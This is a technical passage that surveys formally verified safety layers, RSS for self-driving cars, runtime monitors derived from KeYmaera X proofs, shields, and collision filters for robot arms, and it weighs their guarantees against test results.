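In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety in freeway car-following*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested RSS using recordings of ordinary drivers in Shanghai. They extracted 6,146 cases of one car following another on a freeway, of which 223 were near-crashes. They built RSS into two standard car-following programs and compared these with the human drivers.

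RSS made at least 80 percent of the near-crashes less severe. Time to collision is how long two cars would take to collide if neither changed speed. In most of the near-crashes, its lowest value rose on average from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one program and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the other. An earlier version of the study, *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (Hassanin, Wang and Wu, 2021), found that RSS made 88 percent of the near-crashes less severe.

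The times to collision come from a modified RSS, because Hassanin and colleagues found the original too cautious. For the response time, they used the car's most recent acceleration instead of the highest possible one, and they added a small gap for standing traffic. In the worked example with braking at 4 m/s², this changes the distance required for a car at constant speed from 40 m to 35 m plus the small gap. The modified version allowed higher average speeds and shorter gaps, but it made the acceleration unstable in a few cases, so the researchers had to change the two driving programs too.

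These results are encouraging for following another car on a freeway, the simplest case RSS covers. They do not show how much of the improvement came from RSS, because a computer that constantly monitors the road would probably have avoided some of the near-crashes without RSS.

### IEEE 2846 and the choice of numbers

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has published a standard, IEEE 2846-2022, on what a self-driving car may assume about other road users. For each of a set of common driving situations, it lists the minimum assumptions that developers must consider in their safety models. For example, a car following another has to assume some limit on how hard the car in front will brake.

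The standard requires a limit but does not give its value. In slides on the draft, IEEE (2022) reported finding only two such numbers in existing regulations. German rules let an automated car assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations rule on automatic lane keeping classifies braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

It can be hard to choose what top speed to assume for pedestrians. The working group's review of published measurements found top speeds from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction. At 1.8 m/s, a hidden pedestrian would cover less than 2 m in a second. A car designed to allow for 12.4 m/s would have to drive very slowly past every parked van.

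Researchers have started to take values from real traffic. Certad Hernandez, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) derived limits for the IEEE assumptions from recorded traffic data, and *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) fitted the RSS parameters to driving in Los Angeles. IEEE has since published guidance on choosing values and lists a 2025 amendment that adds lane changes and more types of road user.

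IEEE 2846 does not require developers to use RSS. According to IEEE (2021), the working group also reviewed other models, including Rulebooks and Nvidia's Safety Force Field (SFF). Intel's Jack Weast chaired the group for more than two years. Francesca Favaro of Waymo, the robotaxi company, then became acting chair, as IEEE reported in June 2022. In China, by contrast, an industry alliance approved a standard based on RSS, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*.

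IEEE states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system and does not cover errors in perception or prediction.

### Ice, hills and unreliable sensors

RSS measures positions along and across the lane, so it can treat a curved road as straight. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which uses RSS as a case study in formal verification, notes that this makes the equations of motion linear. But a real car's braking is still limited by the grip it has on a bend or a hill. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how this affects RSS's guarantee and found serious problems, even though Intel funded the research and employed Weast.

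A car's braking depends on the friction between its tyres and the road. On a downhill slope, the tyres press less firmly on the road and gravity pulls the car forward, so the strongest possible braking is

b = g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

where g is 9.8 m/s², μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the angle of the slope. With μ at 0.6, a car can brake at 5.9 m/s² on level ground and at 4.9 m/s² on a 10 percent slope. On ice, μ may be only 0.1. The same slope then cancels the braking completely, and no following distance is long enough.

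Bends reduce braking too, because tyres that are turning the car have less grip left to slow it. If the tyres can provide 6 m/s² in total and the bend uses 5, only about 3.3 m/s² remains for braking. Brakes also wear, overheat and get wet. The car in front may have better brakes or tyres than expected for its model, and the car behind cannot detect this.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe following distance for two cars at 25 m/s under a range of braking abilities and got results from 1.4 m to 727 m. The longest distance applies when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. A car that always kept that distance would be safe in nearly all conditions, but nobody would want to use it.

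Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the formula misses. It compares where the two vehicles stop, but they can collide before then if the rear one brakes harder. Suppose a car at 30 m/s comes up behind a lorry at 20 m/s. The lorry brakes at 3 m/s², and the car responds after half a second, without accelerating, and brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of 4.6 m, because the car travels only that much farther than the lorry before stopping. But the car needs 18.6 m to avoid hitting the lorry while both are still moving. The original proof excluded such cases by assuming that the rear car's minimum braking is weaker than the front car's maximum. An engineer who enters more accurate numbers for a particular pair of vehicles can break that assumption without noticing. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for these cases.

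One proposal for handling the wide range of driving conditions is to divide the operating domain into many small ones. One domain might cover flat, dry motorway at about 55 mph, and another icy hills. Engineers prove a safe distance for each, and the car uses the distance for the domain that matches its surroundings. It can also switch domains based on indirect evidence, for instance by slowing sharply when a ball rolls into the street, since a child may follow. A new vehicle could start below 20 km/h in most conditions and speed up as engineers complete more of the small domains.

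This makes RSS more practical, but the guarantee now holds only if the car has chosen the right domain. If the car mistakes black ice for wet asphalt, the proof is still correct but doesn't cover the road the car is on. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the mathematics of switching between domains to future work.

Sensor errors raise a similar problem, since RSS needs to know where the other cars are. Koopman and colleagues argue that a run of bad readings is always possible, and that a car has too little time to take enough measurements to rule it out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each missed something dangerous once in 30,000 hours, both would miss it together about once in a billion hours. This works if the failures are independent, but heavy snow can affect cameras and laser sensors at the same time.

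Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) make a more basic objection in *Certified Control*. They want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to prevent crashes in a wide range of conditions, and not to brake unnecessarily. RSS can meet the last two requirements only with the car's full perception software, which includes neural networks that nobody can verify. A simpler monitor might ignore laser reflections unless they fill a tenth of the view, to avoid braking for snowflakes, but it could then miss a motorcycle.

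Jackson and colleagues propose that the main controller should supply the evidence that the path ahead is clear. It selects laser readings that show this, and the sensor signs them so that the controller cannot fake them. A small verified monitor then only has to check that the readings cover the path densely enough. They tried this on a model race car. The monitor still depends on the sensors working, but it no longer depends on the neural networks being right.

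### Rule-based checks over learned driving systems

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay on an online forum, suggests using simple, proven code to block any output from a driving neural network that would break the RSS rules. The essay points out that this does not make the network a good driver, and that the guarantee depends on working sensors and on other people obeying the law.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a more cooperative design, built around a learned driving system called TransFuser++. When the network's plan is dangerous, the layer first sends the network the positions of obstacles it has verified, so that the network can plan again. The layer uses the fallback only if the new plan is also unsafe. The network also sends the layer the lane boundaries, which help the layer determine whether an obstacle is in the car's path. The paper proves that this exchange does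 not weaken the layer's guarantee.

Other researchers check much more than distances. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) cites work in which a prioritized catalogue of driving rules substantially reduced violations in simulation. RSS would supply only the safe distances in such a system.

The public depends largely on company accounts for information about what runs in actual cars. Mobileye's *Driving the physical AI evolution* describes "independent, verifiable layers with authority over the AI". In September 2026, Mobileye (2026) named RSS as the foundation of this design in its vehicles, where it helps keep decisions within verifiable limits. The company also divides the driving task among separate components instead of giving it all to one large network. If the layers do have authority over the AI, Mobileye's cars meet the fifth item on the checklist. But neither account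 gives figures for how often RSS overrides the planner or how many crashes it has prevented, so its record can't be compared with that of Auto GCAS, which has saved a dozen aircraft.

### From cars to robots

Mobileye also wants to use its safety methods on robots. In January 2026 it agreed to buy Mentee Robotics, a maker of humanoid robots, for about $900 million. In the announcement, Mobileye (2026) listed RSS among the formal safety models it would bring to humanoids. Eight months later, its account of the technology described RSS as foundational "for automotive applications" and gave no rules for the robot. Nvidia has moved in the same direction with Halos for Robotics, which it introduced in June 2026 (Dotson, 2026).

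The distance formula would be easy to use on a wheeled robot. Suppose the warehouse robot, which moves at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 1 m/s², is following a person. The last term of the formula disappears because people can stop almost instantly. If the robot might accelerate at 1 m/s² during its response time, it has to stay about 2.4 m behind. The rest of RSS is harder to transfer because the sideways rules depend on lanes, which a warehouse floor may not have.

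Drones would need safe distances defined in three dimensions, and a fixed-wing drone cannot use a proper response that ends in a stop. A humanoid robot that freezes in mid-step may fall on the person it stopped to avoid. It also has to touch objects, and sometimes people, to do work such as handing someone a cup, so engineers would have to specify how much force is acceptable and on what, instead of banning all contact. They would also need new right-of-way rules, since no traffic code determines whether a robot or a person carrying a hot pan should go first through a kitchen door.

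## Monitors generated from proofs for robots, trains and aircraft

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved the RSS rules on paper, and engineers then had to turn them into code for each car. Engineers can make mistakes at that step, for example by entering braking values that the proof had excluded. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have automated much of the work between proof and code. Their theorem prover, KeYmaera X, checks every step of a safety proof by computer. Their ModelPlex method (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) then derives a monitor from the proven model. The monitor also checks whether the real machine is behaving like the model, which no advance proof can settle.

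### A braking robot as a program

KeYmaera X works on hybrid programs, which combine a controller's decisions with differential equations for the physics. A safety claim has the form

φ → [α∗]ψ

Here α is one round of control and motion, and the star means that it repeats any number of times. φ describes the permitted starting states and ψ the safe ones. The formula means that if the system starts in a permitted state, every run of the model stays in safe states.

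Take the warehouse robot again, driving straight toward a wall. Let x be its distance from a line just short of the wall, v its speed and a the acceleration that the controller chooses. The robot can brake at b and accelerate at up to A, and the controller runs at least once every T seconds. One round of the model is:

Control: choose a = −b; or a = 0 if v = 0; or any a between −b and A if x ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/2b

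Motion: x′ = −v and v′ = a, for at most T seconds and only while v ≥ 0

A prime marks a rate of change. The controller may always brake, and a robot that has stopped may stay where it is. The controller may choose another acceleration only if the robot could speed up as hard as possible until the next check and still stop in time. The distance in this condition is the RSS following distance for a stationary car ahead. As in the safety filter theorem, how the controller chooses does not matter.

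To prove that x never falls below zero, engineers need an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round preserves. Here the invariant is x ≥ v²/2b, which means that the robot can still stop in the space it has left. The proof has three parts:

1. The robot starts in a state where x ≥ v²/2b. This is the assumption φ.
2. The invariant implies that x ≥ 0, because v²/2b is never negative.
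3. Every round preserves the invariant. While the robot brakes at b, x and v²/2b both shrink at the rate v, so the difference between them stays the same. If the controller chooses another acceleration, the distance test has already left room for T seconds of full acceleration and then braking.

### Three checks at run time

A monitor that checks only whether the system has entered the failure set, here x < 0, acts too late. Checking the invariant is also too late, because braking may no longer be enough once the invariant fails. Mitsch and Platzer therefore use up to three monitors to detect departures from the model while the invariant still holds.

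The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors. For the robot, it accepts exactly the options in the control step. At 2 m/s, with A and b both 1 m/s² and T at 0.1 s, the required distance is about 2.4 m. If the line is 2.5 m away, the main controller may command any acceleration in its range. At 2.3 m it has to brake, and the layer replaces any other command with braking.

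The model monitor compares the robot's latest movement with the physics in the model. If the last readings were x and v, and the readings t seconds later are x⁺ and v⁺, it checks that

x⁺ = x − vt − ½at², v⁺ = v + at, v⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ T

If a robot's model assumes that it brakes at 1 m/s², the robot should slow from 2 m/s to 1.9 m/s in 0.1 s. If its speed is still 1.95 m/s, it is braking at half the assumed rate, and the safety proof no longer applies. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) calls such differences between design-time models and the real world the "reality gap".

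The model monitor can detect the problem too late to prevent a crash. With half the braking, the robot needs 4 m to stop from 2 m/s, so if it started to brake 2.3 m from the line, it would cross the line at about 1.3 m/s. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that a layer can recover from a wrong command by discarding it before the actuators receive it, but cannot undo a movement.

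Engineers set a bound on how far the real motion may differ from the model. The prediction monitor approves a command only if the invariant would hold until the next check under every deviation within that bound. If the floor may stay slippery beyond the next check, engineers have to put the weaker braking into the model. Reducing the braking b to 0.5 m/s² raises the required distance from 2.4 m to 4.6 m.

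Sensor readings never match the model's equations exactly, so a monitor that required an exact match would trigger the fallback all the time. Engineers avoid this by including sensor error, clock drift and actuator disturbance in the model, so that the monitor reacts only to larger deviations.

Mitsch and Platzer showed the difference between the monitors in a simulation of a water tank that must not overflow. At 4 seconds, the controller set the inflow too high, and the controller monitor detected it. From 12 seconds on, the water rose slightly faster than it should have at the commanded flow. The controller monitor could not detect this because the commands were fine, but the model monitor detected it at the next check, at 14 seconds. The disturbance was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank from overflowing.

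### Deriving the conditions

To derive a model monitor, ModelPlex starts from the claim that the model could have produced the new readings from the old ones. The claim is false for some readings, so the prover cannot prove it in general. Instead, the prover simplifies it until only arithmetic on the measured values remains. The layer checks this arithmetic while the machine runs. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a state that satisfies φ and every pair of successive readings passes this check, the latest reading satisfies ψ.

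The slow reasoning happens before the machine runs. Deciding whether an arithmetic formula holds for all real numbers can take doubly exponential time, but evaluating it for given numbers takes time proportional to its length. The monitor guards against rounding errors by calculating with small intervals that are guaranteed to contain the true values.

Mitsch and Platzer left open the remaining step, translating the formula correctly into machine code. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* covers later work on this problem, including VeriPhy, which produces verified executable programs from KeYmaera X proofs.

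### Robots, trains and aircraft compared

Mitsch and Platzer tried ModelPlex on models that they and others had already proved safe with an older version of the prover:

| System | Steps in the safety proof | Operators in the controller monitor | Time to derive the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 38 | 12 | 0.3 s |
| Cruise control | 969 | 78 | 3.3 s |
| Speed limit control | 410 | 163 | 2.1 s |
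| Ground robot | 3,350 | 108 | 23.4 s |
| European Train Control System | 193 | 153 (older tool) | not reported |

In the first four cases, the new prover derived the controller monitor without any manual steps. Every system used the same logic, prover and procedure for deriving monitors, but each needed a new model, invariant and safety proof. The ground robot needed 17 times as many proof steps as the train, probably because its equations of motion have no simple solution. The number of steps is only a rough measure of human effort, because the prover automates many of them.

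The train problem in Platzer and Quesel's *European Train Control System* (2009) is similar to that of the braking robot. The train must stop before the end of the track section that a control centre has authorised, just as the robot must stop before the wall. It may accelerate only if it could still brake in time, and the formula for the required distance is nearly the same. The proof must also cover the radio messages that the control centre uses to change the limit.

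Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) found in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that the safety conditions for ground robots depend on the exact objective and on what the robot and the obstacles can do. Their earlier paper, *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*, distinguishes two objectives. Passive safety means no collision happens while the robot is moving. Passive friendly safety is stricter and also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it.

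The required distance depends heavily on the choice of objective. Suppose a person may walk toward the warehouse robot at 1.5 m/s. In the worst case, the robot speeds up for 0.1 s and then takes 2.1 s to stop, while the person covers 3.3 m. Passive safety therefore requires a distance of about 5.7 m, compared with 2.4 m for a wall. It does not count as a failure if the person then walks into the stationary robot. Like RSS, passive safety makes a proof possible by leaving out collisions that the machine cannot prevent.

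For aircraft, researchers used the prover to check an existing collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft. It advises pilots to climb or descend, taking the advice from a large table that its designers computed by optimisation. In *A formally verified hybrid system for safe advisories in the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) identified the positions and speeds from which each kind of advice is safe. They proved that a pilot who follows the advice from there would never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft.

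They then compared the proven conditions with the advice of a development version of ACAS X and found counterexamples, states in which the advice did not meet the conditions. Because the system can change its advice during an encounter, they also extended the proof to cover later advice. The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight and that the pilot responds within a set time. The counterexamples show that the advice can fail even under these favourable assumptions, but not how often aircraft would get into such states. The developers could examine these specific cases before the system entered service.

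KeYmaera's *Case Study* reports a similar result for a surgical robot. Researchers proved that its control algorithm was unsafe in general, identified what could go wrong, and designed a new algorithm with a machine-checked safety proof. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) shows that the logic also works outside vehicles and robots, though these proofs also need models of the particular processes.

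### Adapting a robot's proof to a car

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) adapts one of these models to Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Bohrer and colleagues had used the model to prove properties of a ground robot that drives from one waypoint to the next. The model is general enough to describe a car because it includes only the waypoint's position relative to the vehicle, the curvature of the path, the speed and the acceleration. It leaves out the steering mechanism and the controller's exact method.

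Ishii could not reuse the proofs themselves because they relied on proof procedures that newer versions of KeYmaera X no longer include, so Ishii proved everything again, following the same outline. Ishii also wrote the monitor by hand, following the ModelPlex approach, and changed Autoware's code to output the necessary data.

Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, each in two simulators, and divided the recordings into at least 1,900 short stretches per simulator. The monitor allowed an error of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. The car met all the model's conditions and reached the waypoint in 84 percent of the stretches in the simpler simulator and 77 percent in the more realistic one. When Ishii reduced the position tolerance to 0.05 m, the figures fell to 64 and 44 percent. In every stretch where the car met the conditions, it reached the waypoint, as the proof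 predicts.

The monitor worked on recordings, so it could not override anything, though Ishii considers it fast enough to run during a drive. The proof covers only how well the car follows its planned path, so a car that accurately followed a path into a pedestrian would pass every check.

Proving may become less of an obstacle. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) presents a program that turns certificates about a system's motion into proofs that KeYmaera X can check. Engineers don't have to trust this program, or AI systems that write proofs, because KeYmaera X rejects faulty proofs. They would still have to check that the model fits the machine.

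### Shields and the limits of enforcement

With KeYmaera X, a person usually has to find the invariant. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018), an algorithm computes the equivalent. Engineers provide an abstract model with a finite number of states and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. The algorithm repeatedly removes states from which the environment could force a violation whatever the controller does, until there are none left to remove. The remaining states are the safe set of the abstract model, and the safety layer, or shield, permits only actions that are certain to lead to states in that set.

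The shield can give a learning controller a list of permitted actions, or it can check the controller's choice and replace it if necessary. One test case was a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, with a valve that must stay in each position for at least three time steps. If the tank holds 100 litres and an open valve adds up to 2 litres per step, the shield must forbid opening the valve when the level is above 94 litres, because the tank could gain 6 litres before the valve can close.

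This saves engineers the search for an invariant, but the number of states grows rapidly with each new variable. Engineers must also divide continuous quantities such as speed into ranges. The guarantee holds only if the abstract model includes everything the real system can do. A basic shield has no equivalent of the model monitor, so if the valve let in 3 litres per step, the shield would keep applying the wrong limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) includes shielding in a plan for systems that use large AI models and lists the accuracy of such abstractions as an open research problem.

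Monitors of this kind are also limited in what they can enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor that observes a program's steps and stops the program before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties. These are rules whose violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone later. "The robot never hits the wall" is a safety property, but "the robot eventually delivers the parcel" is not, because however long the robot has taken, it could still deliver the parcel later. Such monitors also cannot enforce rules that depend on comparing several possible runs, such as some rules against leaking information.

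Only safety properties can be enforced, but not every safety property can be. Stopping a program can prevent its next step, but a moving robot keeps rolling after its program stops. A layer that can change actions has more options than one that can only stop them. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) builds a layer for adaptive cruise control that can suppress, delay or insert events.

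### From English to a running monitor

People usually write safety requirements in ordinary English, which can be ambiguous. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes NASA's Monitoring ICAROUS project, which turns such requirements into monitors. ICAROUS is NASA software that lets drones fly without constant human supervision. One of its requirements is that a drone in flight must stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from other aircraft. If the requirement said "and" instead of "or", the drone could not fly directly above another aircraft at any height.

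An engineer enters the requirement in FRET, a NASA tool that accepts a restricted form of English. The sentence has separate fields for when the rule applies, which component it covers, what must be true and at what times. FRET translates the requirement into temporal logic and shows a diagram of its meaning so the engineer can check it. Ogma converts the logic into the language of Copilot, a monitoring framework, and Copilot generates C code that uses a predictable amount of time and memory. Ogma also generates the software that connects the monitor to the drone's data.

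If the drone breaks the requirement, the monitor alerts the operator but doesn't take control. It checks the failure set directly, so it reacts only when the other aircraft is already too close. ICAROUS has separate functions that predict conflicts and steer away from them, and the monitor shows whether those functions have worked.

The tools are general, but each new system requires some work. FRET accepts any variable names, so engineers have to match each one to a signal that ICAROUS provides. A new requirement also produces new code, which they would have to install on the drone before the flight. Dutle and colleagues suggest ready-made monitors for common requirements, with numbers that the operator can change. The project was still in progress in 2020, when the team had systematically tested FRET's translation into logic but had not yet proved it correct.

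### Safe-ROS

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) propose a safety layer for robots that run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software for connecting robot components. They built it for a small wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The layer's only rule is to stop the robot if an obstacle is within 5 cm. A software agent applies the rule. A separate program between the navigation software and the motors normally passes on speed commands, but replaces them with zero when the agent requests a stop.

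Benjumea and colleagues verified the two parts separately. A model checker explored every possible behaviour of the agent and confirmed that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped. They also proved that the override program always responds to a stop request with a zero speed command and passes other commands through unchanged. This proof covers a simplified model of the program, not the Python code that runs on the robot.

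Neither proof shows that the robot stops before it hits something, because both leave out laser scanner errors, message delays and braking performance. The word "eventually" also sets no deadline, because the model checker could not handle explicit times. The agent's property is therefore not a safety property in Schneider's terms. The 5 cm threshold is the same at every speed, but a robot braking at 1 m/s² can stop within 5 cm only if it is moving slower than about 0.32 m/s, even with no delay.

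In laboratory tests, Benjumea and colleagues moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and the robot stopped every time. They do not report the number of trials. The safety layer shared a computer and a laser scanner with the navigation software, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues plan to separate the layer from the navigation software in a final version.

Benjumea and colleagues call Safe-ROS a "reusable pattern" and suggest aerospace and mining as other uses, but they do not claim a guarantee for the whole system. The pattern consists of the independent agent, the override program and the process for verifying them. A new robot would need its own rules, thresholds and sensor connections. Engineers would have to verify any new rules and decide what counts as safe, since a robot that stops beside a radiation source may still be in danger.

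### LeanSafeHRC

Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, presents a monitor for robots that work beside people. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs, so the code that runs is the code that Rashid verified. Each application supplies its current measurements, such as the distance to the nearest person, the robot's speed and the contact force. It also supplies four thresholds: a warning distance, a stopping distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force.

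The monitor uses these to assign one of four risk levels. The robot continues if the level is "safe", slows down if it is "warning", stops if it is "danger", and makes an emergency stop if it is "emergency". Too much speed raises the level to at least "warning", and too much force raises it to at least "danger", even if the person is far away.

Rashid proved three main properties of the monitor for all possible measurements and thresholds. It chooses only actions that the policy permits at the current risk level, it always chooses the least severe of these, and it lets the robot continue unchanged only if the level is safe. Another application can reuse these proofs without changes if it has the same risk levels and actions. Verified policy engines for software agents similarly separate fixed decision logic from local rules.

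Rashid ran the monitor on seven made-up situations, including a person who comes too close and a robot that pushes too hard, and it responded as intended in all of them. It has not yet run on a robot or with live sensors.

The proofs transfer easily because they contain no model of how a robot moves. They hold for any thresholds, even a stopping distance of zero, at which the monitor would never stop the robot for being too close to a person. Whoever installs the monitor has to calculate a suitable distance based on the robot's brakes, its delays and the speed at which people may approach. For the warehouse robot and a person walking toward it at 1.5 m/s, that distance is about 5.7 m. If an engineer entered 2.4 m instead, every theorem in LeanSafeHRC would still hold, but the robot could hit the person before it stopped.

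## Collision filters meant for any robot arm

A single stopping distance, like the one in LeanSafeHRC, is not enough for a robot arm. An arm can reach for a cup with its hand in free space and still knock its elbow into a shelf, while an arm with shorter links could make the same reach without touching anything. Many learned controllers now output only the hand's movement, without accounting for where the rest of the arm goes, so that one controller can drive arms with different builds.

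*Any-Body Guard* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that requires no training and calculates the safe movements at every step from the robot's geometry. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) proposes a filter that uses one neural network, trained on four robots and tested on a fifth. The network approximates a quantity that engineers can calculate exactly for simple machines but not for arms.

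### The Hamilton-Jacobi value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the general numerical method for finding the whole safe set. It starts with a margin function g, which measures how far a state x is from failure. A common choice is the distance to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative inside the obstacle. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have from x onward if the controller does its best and the disturbances do their worst. It satisfies

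V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

where f gives the next state after action u and disturbance d. The smallest margin from now on is either the margin now or the smallest margin after the best available action, whichever is lower. The safe set contains every state where V is at least zero.

As Hsu and colleagues explain, a computer finds V by setting it equal to g everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. Take a trolley on a track divided into cells, with a wall at the end. At each step it can change its speed by one cell per step, then it moves at the new speed. The margin g is the number of free cells left. Suppose the trolley has two cells left and a speed of three, so V starts at 2. The first pass covers one step, in which the trolley brakes to a speed of two and uses up both cells, so V drops to 0. In the second pass it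 brakes to one and ends up a cell inside the wall, so V drops to −1. Further passes change nothing because the trolley can stop after that. The negative value means that a crash is unavoidable from the starting state, even though that state is outside the failure set.

A filter built on V interferes as little as any correct filter can. Its monitor accepts an action if V would stay at or above zero afterward, whatever the disturbance. Otherwise, the fallback is the action that leads to the highest V.

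The difficulty is the size of the table. With 100 grid points per variable, the trolley's two variables require 10,000 values. Six variables require a trillion, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and every further variable multiplies that by 100, so exact computation is limited to about six variables. A seven-joint arm has 14, seven angles and seven speeds, not counting any needed to describe obstacles.

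### Control barrier functions

Engineers can avoid the table if they settle for a smaller safe set. Dunlap and colleagues did this for their simulated spacecraft, with a function h for each limit. Such an h is a control barrier function if, from every state where h is at least zero, some available command satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the simplest choice, α(h) = γh with a constant γ. If h is the distance from a robot's hand to a wall and γ is 2 per second, the hand may approach at up to 1 m/s from half a metre away but only 0.2 m/s from 10 cm. For most robots the condition is linear in the command, so a computer can find the nearest permitted command at every control step.

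Finding a valid h is harder. The example assumes the hand can change speed instantly. If the hand has momentum, h must include the braking distance, and the designer must prove that a suitable command always exists. Hsu and colleagues report that the known methods for constructing barrier functions tend to work only for restricted kinds of system. Beaudin and colleagues object that many filters for arms use candidate functions without this proof, so those filters have no formal guarantee. The value function V is a valid barrier function wherever it is smooth, but using it brings back the problem of computing it.

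One promising approach for arms is to let the function h describe the room and evaluate it at many points on the robot's body. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) proves that if the points cover the surface closely enough, and the filter keeps every point outside a small buffer around the obstacles, no part of the arm touches an obstacle. More points allow a thinner buffer but take longer to check. Engineers would have to choose new points for a different arm, but h could stay the same.

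*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds such a function from live sensor data and treats whatever the robot is holding as part of its last link. The filter wraps a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. On a simulated benchmark, the filter raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1 to 91.2 percent, and the robot completed more tasks. The filter also ran on a physical Franka FR3 arm while people interfered and obstacles moved.

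### Any-Body Guard

Beaudin and colleagues describe an arm's posture by its joint angles, so each posture of a seven-joint arm is a point in a seven-dimensional space. An obstacle rules out a region of this space that is usually too complicated to describe with a formula, but a single posture is easy to check. A simulator loads the arm's links and joints from the robot's standard description file, places the arm in that posture among models of the surrounding objects, and checks for collisions.

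The filter, which the paper also calls X-Safe, uses this check to build a safe region around the current posture:

1. It starts with a box that contains every posture the arm may reach in one step.
2. It samples random postures in the box, with extra ones close to the current and proposed postures, and checks them all.
3. If too many collide, it searches from the colliding postures back toward the arm's intended movement for the last free posture, and cuts off everything beyond that with a flat boundary.
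4. It samples again in the smaller region, and repeats this for up to 12 rounds until few enough samples collide.

The guarantee is statistical. If the region passes the test, then

P(more than a fraction ε of the region is in collision) ≤ δ, provided that M ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (ετ²)

where M is the number of samples and τ is a setting of the test, usually 0.5. Beaudin and colleagues list ε as 0.02 and δ as 0.005, which means at most a 0.5 percent chance that over 2 percent of the region is unsafe. By the formula, this takes about 2,120 samples, but the listed settings give 1,024. With that many, the formula supports a confidence of about 92 percent instead of 99.5.

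The guarantee also covers the region as a whole, not the particular posture the arm moves to, so a controller that keeps heading for the unsafe 2 percent could collide more than 2 percent of the time. Even a 2 percent rate would be high, since it would mean 20 steps in collision in a 1,000-step episode. The guarantee alone would not justify using the filter in a factory, so the test results matter more.

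When a movement would leave the safe region, the filter shortens the movement without changing its direction. If the region ends 60 percent of the way to the largest permitted movement, the filter cuts every movement in that direction to 60 percent of its length. The arm therefore slows down as it nears an obstacle. If no region passes the test within 12 rounds, the fallback moves the arm toward the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the latest region, which is usually away from the obstacle. When Beaudin and colleagues made the arm stop instead, it got stuck.

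They first tested the filter in simulation on a Franka Panda, a seven-joint arm that had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin and drop it in another. Over 50 episodes, they compared it with an earlier filter, RAIL, which calculates the arm's possible motions from a simplified model:

| | Tasks completed | Time steps in collision | Time steps with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 76% | 24.7% | none |
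| With RAIL | 58% | 2.4% | 24% |
| With Any-Body Guard | 70% | 0.02% | 55% |

With Any-Body Guard, the arm was in collision for about ten of 52,000 or so time steps. The comparison with RAIL is less certain, because RAIL's developers reported no collisions on the same task. Beaudin and colleagues saw collisions when they ran RAIL's published code, and could not tell whether a bug caused them.

The physical tests used a different arm, the xArm7, with a controller that had learned to move objects into a bin. Beaudin and colleagues placed an obstacle in its path that existed only in the simulator, because the controller failed all five runs with a real obstacle of the same size, even without the filter. With the filter and the virtual obstacle, the arm completed four of five runs and got stuck in the other. It never entered the obstacle, but five runs are too few to rule out a collision rate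 of 40 percent. The average run took 169 seconds, compared with 38 seconds without filter or obstacle.

In a separate test, a person steered the arm with a 3D mouse and tried to hit real boxes. The filter held the arm back in every attempt the researchers describe, but they don't say how many attempts there were.

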